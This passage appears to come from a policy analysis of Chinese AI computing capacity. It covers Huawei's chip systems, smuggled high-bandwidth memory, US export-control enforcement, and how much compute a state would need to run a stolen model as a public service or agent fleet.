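For larger uses, the argument depends on Chinese chips. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, contends that Western writers compare single chips when they should compare whole systems, because China can link many weaker chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix, for example, joins 384 chips with 128 GB of memory each, for a total of 49 terabytes. The hypothetical model needs 12.5 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so a single CloudMatrix could hold three copies.

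Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive in large systems. It adds that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well its new 8,192-chip system will perform.

Chinese chips already run popular models, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. A commenter on ChinaTalk says Chinese labs are redesigning their models around the limited memory speed of Huawei's chips. Someone who steals a model benefits less from this approach, because they have to use the model's existing design.

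Tighter enforcement may even help Huawei. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects Chinese chips to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end AI chip market this year. Shares in Huawei's suppliers rose in late November because investors expected the new US rules to push more developers towards domestic chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026).

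But Huawei's growth depends on high-bandwidth memory, which smugglers also carry. AI chips use stacks of this memory placed beside the processor, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year use foreign memory, either smuggled or from a stockpile that Chinese firms built up before US controls took effect in December 2024. Accounting for their speeds, those chips equal about 370,000 H100e, or 42% of the computing power Huawei will produce this year. The stockpile should run out this year.

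With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under a million H100e in 2028. That is still twice the 2025 smuggling flow and enough to add about seven of the hypothetical public services in a year. If smuggled memory were ten times the domestic supply, Huawei could make 11 million. Epoch AI calls that much smuggling implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion. But the memory for each extra H100e would cost about $4,000, while the same computing power in B300 servers costs $27,500 at American prices. Enforcement agents may therefore do more to limit China's total computing power by intercepting memory than servers.

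### What would reverse the answer

The answer depends most on how much the state wants to use the model. The estimate for the public service assumes that each person asks only a few questions a day.

If each of the 300 million users instead had an agent working for 15 minutes a day, with use spread evenly around the clock, about 3 million agents would be running at any moment. At nine agents per B300, they would need about 330,000 chips, or 830,000 H100e.

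Suppose Beijing were willing to use at most a fifth of the country's computing power for this. At the end of 2026, that would be about 720,000 H100e if smuggling stayed at its 2025 level, or 630,000 if it fell by 90%. Neither is enough, so the state would have to wait for new chips. If supply kept growing at the 2026 rate, the wait would be about four months with smuggling at its 2025 level and ten months with the 90% cut, so enforcement would delay the state by roughly half a year.

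At an hour a day for each person, the agents would need about 3.5 million H100e, nearly all the computing power in China. No government could requisition that much without shutting down the rest of its AI industry. The state would have to build up supply over years, and a 90% cut in smuggling would then keep out 1.3 million H100e every three years, more than a third of what it needed.
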